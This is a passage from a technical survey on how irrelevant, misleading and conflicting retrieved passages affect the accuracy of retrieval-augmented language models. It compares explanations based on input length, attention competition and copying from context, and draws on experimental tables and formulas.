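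One question was who owned the Millennium Falcon, a spaceship in *Star Wars*, before Han Solo. The gold passage states that Solo won it from Lando Calrissian. The model answered "Han Solo" when given only that passage, and again when given two more passages about Solo and the ship. When the added passages were instead about the novelist Richard Yates and the history of Android, it correctly answered "Lando Calrissian".

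The table gives accuracy in percent when the gold passage came last, directly before the question:

| Model | Gold passage only | 1 hard distractor | 8 hard distractors | 1 random | 8 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.4 | 42.8 | 37.5 | 48.6 | 56.1 |
| MPT 7B | 21.5 | 17.9 | 19.4 | 21.3 | 29.1 |
| Phi-2 | 44.4 | 42.3 | 34.2 | 45.9 | 42.6 |
| Falcon 7B | 43.3 | 36.0 | 24.2 | 40.9 | 37.0 |

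Hard distractors lowered the accuracy of all four models, and a single one lowered Llama 2's by almost 14 points. Random passages raised MPT's accuracy by nearly eight points but only lowered Falcon's. Llama 2's accuracy fell with a few random passages, recovered as their number grew, and peaked at 58.6% with 14. The position of the gold passage also mattered. When it came first, far from the question, eight random passages cut Llama 2's accuracy to 31.1%.

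The better evidence that random passages can help comes from a more realistic test, in which Llama 2 received whatever the retriever found. With four retrieved passages, it answered 18.7% of the test questions correctly. Adding 15 random passages in front of those four raised this to 25.3%. Retrieving ten passages instead of four raised it only to 21.1%, so the random passages helped more than the extra search results.

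This gain was larger with a keyword search, where accuracy rose from 20.3% to 29.3%, and it persisted when Reddit posts or strings of random words replaced the Wikipedia passages. Falcon, which had only lost accuracy in the earlier test, gained in this one. Cuconasu and colleagues therefore advised developers to retrieve three to five passages and fill the rest of the input with random ones. They suggested that the extra text might stop the model's attention from concentrating too narrowly, and they measured the entropy of the attention scores, which is higher when attention is spread more evenly. It was about three times as high with random passages added as with the gold passage alone, though they did not regard this as a definitive explanation.

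### What the prompt had to do with it

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated these experiments with closely matching results, then looked for causes in the set-up. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens and told the model to reply "NO-RES" if no passage held the answer. The software also cut off every reply after 15 tokens and gave the models plain text instead of the chat format they were trained on.

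Mazuryk and colleagues dropped the five-token limit and the NO-RES option, allowed 100 tokens, and used the chat format. The table shows accuracy, in percent, with the gold passage alone and with 14 random passages in front of it:

| Model | Original prompt, gold only | Original prompt, 14 random | Revised prompt, gold only | Revised prompt, 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
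| Llama 3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon 3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

Under the original prompt, random passages raised Llama 3's accuracy by over 50 points. With only the gold passage, the model mostly wrote a blank line followed by a reminder to extract five tokens, and extra text made this failure rarer. Under a new prompt that didn't cause such failures, random passages lowered each model's accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Changing the prompt had a much larger effect, raising Llama 2's accuracy with the gold passage alone by 20 points.

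The effect still depends on how the instruction is worded. With another revised instruction, adding 14 random passages raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by about two points and lowered Llama 2's by five.

Mazuryk and colleagues tried the revised prompt only with the gold passage present, not in the realistic test where Cuconasu and colleagues had found their most convincing gains. The same output failures probably explain those gains, but nobody has shown this. Mazuryk and colleagues also did not repeat the hard-distractor test with the revised prompt, so the old prompt may account for part of the 14 points that Llama 2 lost to one hard distractor.

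Passages without the answer can sometimes help by making clear what kind of answer is wanted. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports how strongly models favour the correct next word after different kinds of text. Irrelevant or random text slightly lowered the correct word's score in every model except the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. Related text could raise it. When Llama 3.1 8B had to continue "In Argentina, people speak the language of", its top choices included "love" and "football". After a sentence about the main language of Russia, they were "Spanish" and similar words. A properly worded question is less ambiguous, so a distractor can help less in this way.

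### Grading passages by how much they mislead

The division into hard and random distractors is coarse, because two passages on the same topic can differ greatly in how often they mislead a model. Amiraz and colleagues replaced it with a score. They give a model the question and one irrelevant passage, and tell it to answer from the passage or write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not hold the answer. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is the probability that the model answers anyway:

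$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

If the model gives "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.3, the passage scores 0.7. The score takes little computation because the model only has to process the prompt and output one probability.

The score's weakness is that a model can ignore the instruction and answer from memory, which gives a high score to a passage that had no effect. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score only to rank passages for the same question, where memory should affect all the scores alike. When they tested ordinary question answering with the gold passage in the prompt, distractors with higher scores lowered accuracy more. The scores agreed closely across seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, so a passage that misleads one model is likely to mislead others.

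Most passages scored near 0 or near 1. A model usually either refused to answer or answered with high confidence, so the average harm of a distractor doesn't show the large differences between individual passages.

Because a small collection may contain no misleading passages for a given question, Amiraz and colleagues also made some. One method changes the search itself. It subtracts the vector of the right answer, multiplied by a weight λ, from the vector of the question:

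$$E(q, a) = E_Q(q) - \lambda E_D(a)$$

The search then favours passages that are close to the question and far from its answer. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of distractor. Besides passages on a related topic, these were:

- **Hypothetical:** the passage gives an answer for a different situation, such as what couples in ancient Rome did for a fifth anniversary when the question is about the traditional gift.
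- **Negation:** the passage mentions a wrong answer in order to deny it, for example by calling it a common misconception.
- **Uncertain claim:** the passage says that something may be the case, such as one theory of how the Egyptians built the pyramids.

For a considerable share of questions, the most misleading passage from all the methods combined was much worse than the most misleading one from any single method used alone. Tests that use only retrieved distractors can therefore miss some of the worst cases.

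### Newer models

All the models in the dispute over random passages were small. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 270 questions about long documents such as reports and manuals. The model received the source document either alone or with two or four others, each 10 to 40 pages long. The random distractors were hard distractors collected for other questions, so they were similar in length and type.

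| Model | Source alone | 2 hard | 2 random | 4 hard | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

Four hard distractors lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 5.6 points and grok-4.3's by 6.2 points, both more than chance would explain. Gemini-3.5-flash's score hardly changed. The gap between hard and random distractors is clear only for gpt-5-mini, and only when the results for two and four documents are combined. This gap may be partly due to length, because the inputs with hard distractors were 6 to 11% longer. Each figure comes from a single run, and one point corresponds to fewer than three questions.

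Distraction can also be tested on code repositories. In *Beyond Code Snippets*, Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) matched questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow to Java projects by searching for each project's name. Some matches were accidental because the name appeared in an unrelated context. For these questions, a search of the project's files can return little except distractors.

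They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet access to the project through agents that retrieved files and the links between them. Two language models graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the average grades:

| Model | Related questions, no retrieval | Related, with retrieval | Unrelated questions, no retrieval | Unrelated, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.95 | 7.48 | 6.20 |
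| GPT-4o | 6.93 | 5.20 | 7.06 | 4.17 |

Claude's answers improved slightly when the project matched the question and became clearly worse when it did not. In another table, Alebachew and colleagues report an even lower grade for Claude on unrelated questions, 5.43. GPT-4o lost 2.9 points on unrelated questions, but it also lost 1.7 on related ones, so most of its loss seems to come from the retrieval set-up itself. The grades without retrieval were probably high partly because the models had seen many of these forum answers in training. Their grades were lower on questions posted after their training data ended.

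### Passages that give a wrong answer

A distractor can also contradict the right answer. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) studied this with 100 questions about common misconceptions. Without retrieval, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. Yigit-Sert then gave each model three passages per question, taken from Wikipedia or written by a model told to write a plausible falsehood, and counted how many of those correct answers became wrong.

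| Passages | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 from Wikipedia | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 2 from Wikipedia, 1 false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 1 from Wikipedia, 2 false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

In one example, the model said the human brain has 86 billion neurons, but after receiving false passages it said 97 billion. Yigit-Sert also rated the confidence of the wording by hand and found that wrong answers sounded much more certain after false passages.

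In the first row, GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 correct answers when all three passages came from Wikipedia, and only three more when a falsehood replaced one of them. Yigit-Sert chose the Wikipedia passages with a keyword search for the question and its right answer, but did not check that each one contained the answer, so some were probably distractors. Because the questions concern misconceptions, some passages may also have described the misconception. The study is small, but it shows that retrieval can lead a model to answer wrongly when it would have been right without it, even if nobody wrote the passages to mislead.

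Conflicts also arise when a source keeps old versions of its entries. *MINTEVAL* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on material that changes over time, such as successive versions of Wikipedia articles and software projects. Some systems retrieved entries, while others kept a running memory or read everything. Their average accuracy was 27.9%. They correctly answered 47.5% of questions about the latest value and 21.0% of questions about an earlier one, and they did worse as the number of later changes grew. The inputs averaged 138,800 tokens, however, and Lee and colleagues attribute most errors to the retrieval and memory steps, which often failed to supply the right version.

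### Which distractors hurt, and on which models

Across the experiments with text, distractors close to the question usually did more harm than unrelated ones. This held for on-topic sentences in arithmetic problems, for all four small models that Cuconasu and colleagues tested with eight distractors, and for gpt-5-mini with whole documents. Gemini-3.5-flash was an exception, but its differences were too small to matter.

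The size of the loss is less settled. Llama 2 lost about 14 points with one hard distractor, whereas the models in MUDDLE lost between one and six with four long ones. Newer models are probably more robust, but the prompts, questions and scoring also changed, and the old prompt may have exaggerated Llama 2's loss. With random passages, small models lost zero to three points under the better of the two revised prompts. That range applies to short factual answers. On hard problems that need long reasoning, unrelated text lowered gpt-oss-120b's score by 10 points in mathematics and 21 in science, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview lost at most 2.5.

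False passages caused errors even in GPT-4o, a much larger model than Llama 3.1 8B. With three false passages, the two models lost nearly the same share of their correct answers. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show how much of the damage remains in those models.

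## Three explanations: length, competition and copying

When a retriever passes on five rows of the in-car table instead of one, the generator's input gets longer. It also gains rows that resemble the Valero row and can draw the model's attention away from it, and addresses such as 899 Ames Ct, which the model may copy simply because they are there. Researchers have blamed each of these changes for the damage to factual consistency.

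The three explanations predict different results and imply different fixes. If length does the damage, thousands of blank spaces should hurt about as much as other rows. If competition does, similar rows should hurt but blank spaces should not. If copying does, even one unrelated word should make the model more likely to answer with that word. The fix would be a shorter input for length, a cleaner input for competition, and a change inside the model for copying.

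### Length

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) make the best case for length as the explanation in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short tasks that models handle fairly well and put filler between the evidence and the question. The tasks were school arithmetic, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, programming problems, and a simple exercise that lists the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three.

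A model might fail on a long input because it cannot find the evidence. One way to test this is to have the model recite the evidence and question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy on the same problems still fell by 24.2%.

Essays may distract the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. One problem stated that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model correctly wrote that x2 is 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not answer. At 30,000 spaces, accuracy fell by at least 7 points on every task, and by 48 points for Llama on the sum of three variables. When all the spaces came first and the evidence was next to the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points.

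In their last experiment the model could not attend to the filler at all. An attention mask is a setting that blocks chosen tokens from a model's attention. Du and colleagues masked every filler token but kept the position numbers, so the model attended to the same words as in the short problem and only the distance between evidence and question was different. The table gives accuracy without filler, in percent, and the change in points with 30,000 masked tokens:

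| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | Change | Mistral 7B, no filler | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
| School arithmetic | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
| Programming | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

The smallest loss was 7.9 points. With no distractor in sight, neither competition nor copying seems able to explain it.

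On programming, however, Llama lost 50 points with masked filler but only 19.4 with visible spaces. If length alone caused the loss, masking the filler should not have made it worse, so masking may do some damage of its own.

Larger commercial models were also steadier. At 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost between 0 and 7 points, depending on the task, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on arithmetic. Claude lost 67.6 points on MMLU, but its results are hard to interpret. Its figures for the variable and programming tasks are identical at every length, so one of those rows is probably a mistake.

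Du and colleagues also had the model recite the evidence first and then answer from the recitation alone. With about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's arithmetic score from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method removes both the essays' content and their length, so the gain doesn't show which of the two had lowered the score.

### Competition for attention

In the competition explanation, distractors take attention away from the gold passage because softmax attention weights sum to one. Gao and colleagues worked out how fast the gold passage loses attention as hard distractors replace weaker ones in an input of fixed length.

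Suppose each token of the gold passage has the attention score z. A token in a weak distractor, such as a filler sentence, scores lower by a margin Δ_e. A token in a hard distractor scores lower by a smaller margin, Δ_h. There are T distractor tokens in total, and a share p of them are hard. The terms in the softmax total are then:

- the gold passage: e^z
- the weak distractors: (1 − p) · T · e^(z − Δ_e)
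- the hard distractors: p · T · e^(z − Δ_h)

Dividing everything by e^z gives the share of attention on the gold passage:

$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b + c}, \qquad a = T e^{-\Delta_e}, \quad b = T e^{-\Delta_h}$$

The 1 stands for the gold passage, a for the pull of the distractors if all were weak, b for their pull if all were hard, and c for the question and the instructions. The formula treats the gold passage as a single token. Counting all its tokens would shrink a, b and c by the same factor, which would change the height of the curve but not the ratio of b to a.

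With a = 1, b = 20 and c = 0, the attention on the gold passage is:

| Share of hard distractors | Denominator | Attention on the gold passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1 + 0.9 + 2 = 3.9 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 1 + 0.8 + 4 = 5.8 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 1 + 0.5 + 10 = 11.5 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 + 0 + 20 = 21 | 0.05 |

Attention falls by 0.45 between no hard distractors and all hard distractors, and the first tenth accounts for 0.24 of that, more than half. Each tenth adds 1.9 to the denominator, which nearly doubles it at the start, when it is 2, but raises it by only a tenth at the end, when it is 19.1. The slope of the curve is −(b − a) divided by the square of the denominator, so the curve is about 110 times as steep at the start as at the end.

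Gao and colleagues checked the key assumption that hard distractors score much closer to the gold passage than weak distractors (filler) do. A model runs many attention computations in parallel, called heads, and only 1 to 2% of them are mainly responsible for finding relevant text. In those heads of Llama 3.1 8B, filler scored 7 to 10 below the gold passage and hard distractors only 2 to 3 below. The average gap between the two kinds was 5.83, so a hard token received about e^5.83, or 340, times as much attention as a filler token. If one distractor in ten is hard, the hard ones therefore receive 97% of the attention given to distractors.

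Gao and colleagues then measured the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3-Next 80B on four question sets, with 200 questions per setting. Each input was 128,000 tokens long and held one gold passage, shuffled among distractors of 100 to 150 tokens each. The weak distractors were either one filler passage repeated ("The grass is green. The sky is blue") or random Wikipedia passages. They replaced a growing share of these with hard distractors.

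When Qwen2.5 7B answered questions people had typed into Google, with repeated filler in the input, the first tenth of hard distractors caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy, compared with the 10% expected from a steady decline. Most other combinations of model, questions and filler also showed an early drop, including those with the 80-billion-parameter model. The input length stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain these losses.

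The formula predicts the exact curve less well. With a ratio of 340, more than 90% of the lost attention would disappear in the first tenth, so 58% is a gentler drop than the formula predicts. The ratio comes from a different model, and 200 questions give noisy estimates, but accuracy probably does not fall in proportion to attention anyway.

An attempt to use the theory also failed. Dividing all attention scores by 0.9 makes softmax favour the highest scores more strongly, which should help the gold passage, but Llama's accuracy fell at every share of hard distractors. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to work with undivided scores and that any change disrupts it. They may be right, but their evidence for the mechanism then rests on measured scores and the shape of the curves, without a successful intervention. Length also mattered, since most of the gain in their filtering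 experiments came from the shorter input.

### The strongest of many distractors

Gao and colleagues' formula uses the average pull of each kind of distractor, while Ghaffari and colleagues looked at the strongest single distractor. If distractor scores vary at random, a larger collection is more likely to include one with an unusually high score. For example, the highest of 10 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 1.5, and the highest of 1,000 averages about 3.2.

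Suppose that one distractor has a probability q of staying below the score at which it takes too much attention from the gold entry. The chance that all N distractors stay below it is q^N, which leads to an upper limit on accuracy:

$$A_N \le a_0 + (1 - a_0)\,q^N$$

Here a_0 is the accuracy when the gold entry gets too little attention, for example from guessing. If q is 0.999, the chance that all the distractors stay below the danger point is 90% with 100 distractors but only 37% with 1,000. To keep accuracy constant, the gold entry's lead has to grow slowly with N, roughly as the square root of log N, so a model with a fixed lead will eventually fail.

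N is the number of distractors that can plausibly compete, so a page of blank space adds little to it and a page of hotel rows adds a lot. The formula assumes a single attention step and independent, normally distributed scores, while a real generator has many layers whose scores are related.

The test of the predicted decline is weak. GPT-4o had to find a fact hidden among 100 to 1,000 sentences from a novel, along with decoy sentences that gave other values in the same phrasing. It answered correctly in all 10 trials with 100 sentences and in 8 of 10 at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. Even if the three larger sizes are pooled, the difference could easily be chance. The errors are more informative, since every wrong answer was one of the decoy values.

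### Copying from the context

The third explanation, copying, is that a model tends to favour any token in its input, relevant or not. *Llama See, Llama Do*, by Niu, Yuan and colleagues, calls this tendency contextual entrainment.

Five models answered questions such as "What color are mangoes on the inside?" with a short text placed in front. The text could be a related fact (bananas are white inside), an unrelated fact (the capital of Canada is Ottawa) or a single random word such as "Promotion". In all five models, the word from the added text became more likely as the answer, even when it was the random word. Its probability typically rose by a factor of 10 to 100.

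Even after increasing by those factors, most of the words remained unlikely answers, because they started at probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. When the model had to name Greece's continent, "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the probability of "Asia".

Niu and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible. They attached a switch to each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B and trained the switches to turn off as few heads as possible while favouring the correct word over the distracting one. For questions about capital cities, turning off 36 heads was enough. The distracting city ranked about 1,757th among the model's candidates for the next word when the prompt had no distracting statement, and about 38th when it had one. With the statement still in the prompt and the 36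 heads off, the city fell back to about 1,290th. Turning off the heads worsened the model's spelling correction and translation by at most about 3 points.

This is the best causal evidence for any of the three explanations, because the intervention reduced the effect. But the correct capital ranked first on average with or without the distracting statement. In this test, copying narrowed the gap between the correct answer and a wrong one, but seldom put the wrong one first.

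Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured the effect on whole sentences in 26 models, and on the answers of six of them. The question "Which country is Tokyo in?" might follow a true statement about another city ("Paris is part of France") or a false one about the same city ("Tokyo is part of France"). Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Model | Question alone | After a true statement about something else | After a false statement about the same thing |
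|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 79.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 57.0 | 7.6 | 29.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 80.8 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 67.4 | 54.4 | 38.1 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 80.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 |

Base models, which only continue text, had large drops in score. Instruction-tuned models, the kind a RAG system normally uses, lost 0 to 7 points after a true statement about something else and 12 to 24 points after a false statement about the same thing. The false statement is a simple version of a conflicting entry.

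Liu and Chu also searched for the responsible heads separately for 16 kinds of fact, such as a city's country or a fruit's colour. Between 2 and 4% of heads turned up in at least half of the searches. Normally, having a sentence in the input made the models about 7.5 times as likely to output each of its tokens. Turning off the shared heads reduced that to about 3 times. Accuracy after a distracting statement rose from 60.7% to 64.5%, averaged over the six models, but accuracy on questions with no statement in front fell by 2.3 points.

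The statement had lowered accuracy by about 17 points, so halving the copying recovered less than a quarter of the loss. Copying by other heads may account for some of the remaining loss, but copying is probably not the whole explanation even in this simple setting.

Niu and colleagues concluded that each kind of fact has its own set of copying heads. Zheng and Shi (2026) dispute this in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. They tested 19 kinds of relation with prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", in which Tokyo competes with Beijing. A search over all the relations together produced 80 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and 75 of these also appeared in at least one of the 19 searches over a single relation.

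That overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because if each of the 19 searches had picked 80 heads at random, about 63 of the 80 heads in the shared set would still have appeared at least once. Stronger evidence comes from the average separate search, which had about 33 heads in common with the shared set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Switching off the shared set more than restored the correct answer's lost lead over the distracting one and left ordinary completions nearly intact. Switching off heads that the separate searches rarely found had almost no effect.

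If the same heads copy across many kinds of fact, a developer could in principle switch them off once instead of searching for new ones for every type of question. None of these studies tested this on retrieved passages. A generator has to copy "200 Alester Ave" from the gold row, so suppressing copying in general could remove the right address along with the wrong one.

Whether larger models copy less depends on the text. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) compared seven Cerebras-GPT models, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, in *Better and Worse with Scale*. They measured the boost to a distracting word's logit, the raw score that softmax turns into a probability. For a false statement such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", the boost fell from 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest. For a random word unrelated to the question, it rose from 0.82 to 1.97, the highest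 of the seven. A second model family, Pythia, showed the same pattern.

Resistance to false statements can be a disadvantage in RAG. If Valero moves and someone updates row 4, the new address contradicts whatever the model memorized, and a model that resists contradiction may ignore the update. Kukreja and colleagues tested older models without instruction tuning, so the trend may not hold for the generators people use now.

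### Same length, different passages

To separate competition from length, researchers have to keep the length fixed and change only the content. Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *More Documents, Same Length*. They used questions that need facts from several documents, and varied the number of documents while keeping the input length and the position of the relevant facts constant. The models had more trouble with more documents, so length was not the only difficulty.

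Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*. They gave two small models questions with 20 snippets of 50 words each, one of which contained the answer. In the hard version, the other 19 were the top results of a keyword search, excluding any that contained the answer. The second version replaced 15 of those 19 with passages that the search had ranked far down. Both versions had the same number of snippets and nearly the same length.

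| Model and score | Gold snippet only | With 19 hard distractors | With 4 hard and 15 distant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, exact match (%) | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 |
| Phi-2, token F1 | 0.704 | 0.459 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, exact match (%) | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, token F1 | 0.683 | 0.387 | 0.455 |

The swap improved both models' results, and every gain except Qwen's in exact match was statistically significant. Competition therefore causes some damage that length does not explain.

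It does not account for all the damage here, though. Phi-2 lost 28 points with the hard distractors, and the swap recovered only 6 of them. The other 22 could come from the longer input, the number of snippets, or the four hard distractors that remained. The softmax formula makes the last plausible. In the worked example, the gold passage's attention share is 0.17 when four of the 19 distractors are hard, compared with 0.05 when all 19 are hard and 0.50 when none are. Repantis and colleagues did not test a version with 19 distant snippets, which would have separated these causes.

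The result also depends heavily on how the snippets were cut. With 80-word snippets, Qwen scored 31.0% with the gold snippet alone and 29.5% with 19 hard distractors, so the swap had almost nothing to recover and did not improve exact match. The 50-word gold snippets were centred on the answer, which made the task easier with no distractors and left more room for the score to fall when distractors were added.

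### Neutral text against rival statements

Liu compared all the conditions within one task, recalling the secret code of the river. For each trial there was a short input with nothing added and three longer ones with equal lengths. The first was full of neutral text (random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence). The second had statements in the same form as the target, such as codes for other things. The third had neutral text behind an attention mask, as in Du and colleagues' experiment. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the results on long inputs were:

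| Added text | Input length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible | 32,000 tokens | 96–99% |
| Neutral, masked | 32,000 tokens | 48–54% |
| Statements in the same form | 8,000–32,000 tokens | 11–21% |

Neutral text barely reduced accuracy, so length alone does little harm in a simple lookup, at least for this model. Neutral text also had little effect on three of the other four models at the lengths Liu tested, up to about 4,000 tokens. The exception was OLMo 2 1B, whose accuracy fell to 91% at about 2,000 tokens.

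The masked result undermines the best evidence for the length explanation. Liu repeated Du and colleagues' masking on MMLU and found a similar loss of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. But in the lookup task, the same filler did no harm when the model could read it and lowered the score by 46 points when a mask hid it. Masking leaves thousands of empty positions between the evidence and the question, which doesn't happen in training. That gap probably causes the loss, which would also explain why Llama did worse on programming with masked filler than with visible spaces.

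Random numbers were among the harmless fillers, which also limits the copying explanation. If models simply favoured any token in their input, thousands of stray numbers should have led them to give wrong codes. Those numbers may have become slightly more likely as answers, as in Niu and colleagues' experiments, but not by enough to displace the right code.

Almost all the damage came from the conflicting entries, and it grew with their number. With one conflicting code for the river in an input of about 2,000 tokens, the probability that Qwen2.5 1.5B assigned to the right code fell to about a quarter of its former value. With two conflicting codes it fell to about a tenth, and with six or more to about 3%.

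The collapse in accuracy that Liu reported is partly a measure of how ambiguous the input had become. Nothing in the input marks one of the river's codes as the right one, so even a perfect reader could only guess. On average, about 0.8 statements gave the river a rival code at 512 tokens, 3.2 at 2,048 and 50 at 32,768. Among inputs with at least one such conflict, picking one of the river's codes at random would be right roughly 43% of the time at 512 tokens and 27% at 2,048. The five models scored 25 to 52% on these inputs, which is about what guessing would achieve.

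The ambiguity is still a problem for a RAG system. If the in-car table has two rows for Valero with different streets, no generator can choose correctly without another clue, such as a date. But the experiment provides less evidence about distractors that a careful reader could rule out, such as the hospital row.

Liu also recorded the attention mass on the target statement, using the eight heads that attended to it most in the short input. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this attention mass explained 35 to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of input length explained 2 to 8%. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the attention mass fell to about 0.35, and then rose steeply. Such a threshold might be one reason why accuracy in Gao and colleagues' tests did not follow the softmax formula closely.

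Attention mass is a good predictor mostly because conflicts reduce it. In inputs without conflicts, it explained only 2 to 10% of the variation. Liu also did not test whether changing the attention changes the answers, so low attention could be either a cause or a symptom of the model's errors. The head-switching studies did intervene in the model, but to test the copying explanation.

All of Liu's lookup tests used models of at most 3 billion parameters and one invented kind of fact. Every input above about 2,000 tokens with same-form statements also contained a conflict, so Liu could not measure the effect of format alone at those lengths.

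### Reasoning tasks and newer models

Length may still matter when the model has to reason as well as look something up. Liu gave Qwen2.5 1.5B MMLU questions with about 4,000 tokens of added text. Its accuracy was 59.1% with nothing added, 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with blank spaces. Spaces did by far the most harm, perhaps because long runs of them are rare in ordinary text. Du and colleagues had chosen spaces as the least distracting filler, so their results with spaces may also overstate the harm from length.

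Liu's test of visible text on MMLU stops at 4,000 tokens, so a real length effect could still exist at 30,000. Rodionov and colleagues' test provides evidence for one. The Shakespeare plays that shortened the models' reasoning contained nothing that resembled a solution, so competition and copying are both poor explanations of the lost accuracy.

For a system that looks up an address or a phone number, the evidence favours competition, especially from entries that contradict the gold entry. Copying probably contributes by making the rival value easier to produce once the model has read it. The two are hard to separate because the attention heads that copy a value also have to attend to it. Luo and colleagues likewise attribute the small losses in their document test to closeness of topic rather than length.

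Recent models also do not always show either effect. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested reasoning over graphs, which are networks of linked items, in inputs of 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 38% and 44% at every length. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 71% to 60%, but a drop that size could be chance in this test. The type of distractor made no clear difference for either model or for the smaller Qwen3.5 35B. The distractors included essays, code and Wikipedia text, which are all closer to Liu's neutral filler than to a second address for Valero.

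## Training the retriever on the generator's results

If replies mix facts mainly because the retriever passes on competing rows, the most direct remedy is to train it to leave those rows out. A generator that receives only the Valero row has no hospital address to copy.

Two things make that training hard. First, it normally requires examples that mark the right row, and dialogue collections rarely have them. They record the reply "Valero is located at 200 Alester Ave" but not that it rests on row 4. Second, the retriever can't easily learn from the replies instead, even though a wrong reply suggests a wrong row. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how much the error changes when a score changes slightly, and picking a row is all or nothing. Suppose the retriever scores row 4 at 2.1 and row 5 at 2.3. Raising row 4 to 2.2 changes nothing, because the retriever still picks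 row 5. The gradient is therefore zero and doesn't show which scores to correct.

### Guessing the right row

Qin and colleagues tried to get around both problems in their in-car assistant. Their retriever sums the word vectors of the conversation into one vector and the cell vectors of each row into another. It takes the dot product of the conversation vector with each row vector and applies softmax to get a weight for each row. It then adds the weighted average of the row vectors to the conversation vector and repeats the comparison, three times in all. A final softmax gives each row a probability, and the system keeps the most probable row.

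The generator chooses the column as it writes. At each word, it compares its current state with the column names, so "address" should score high after "Valero is located at". The system multiplies each column score by 1 in the chosen row and by 0 in every other row, then adds the results to the scores the generator uses to pick its next word. If row 4 is chosen, this raises the score of "200 Alester Ave" but not that of "899 Ames Ct". The generator can still pick the wrong address, because it also has its own score for every value in the table.

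Qin and colleagues trained the row choice with distant supervision, using labels guessed by a rule. The rule is the same string matching they used to check consistency, so row 4 becomes the label for the gas station conversation. Each dialogue gets a single label for all its turns, so if a driver asks about a gas station and then about a coffee shop, the label is wrong for one of the two requests.

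### A soft version of the choice

Their other method trains the retriever on the generator's results. During training, it replaces the all-or-nothing choice with an approximation called Gumbel-Softmax, which gives row j the share

$$T_j = \frac{\exp\big((\log a_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big((\log a_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}$$

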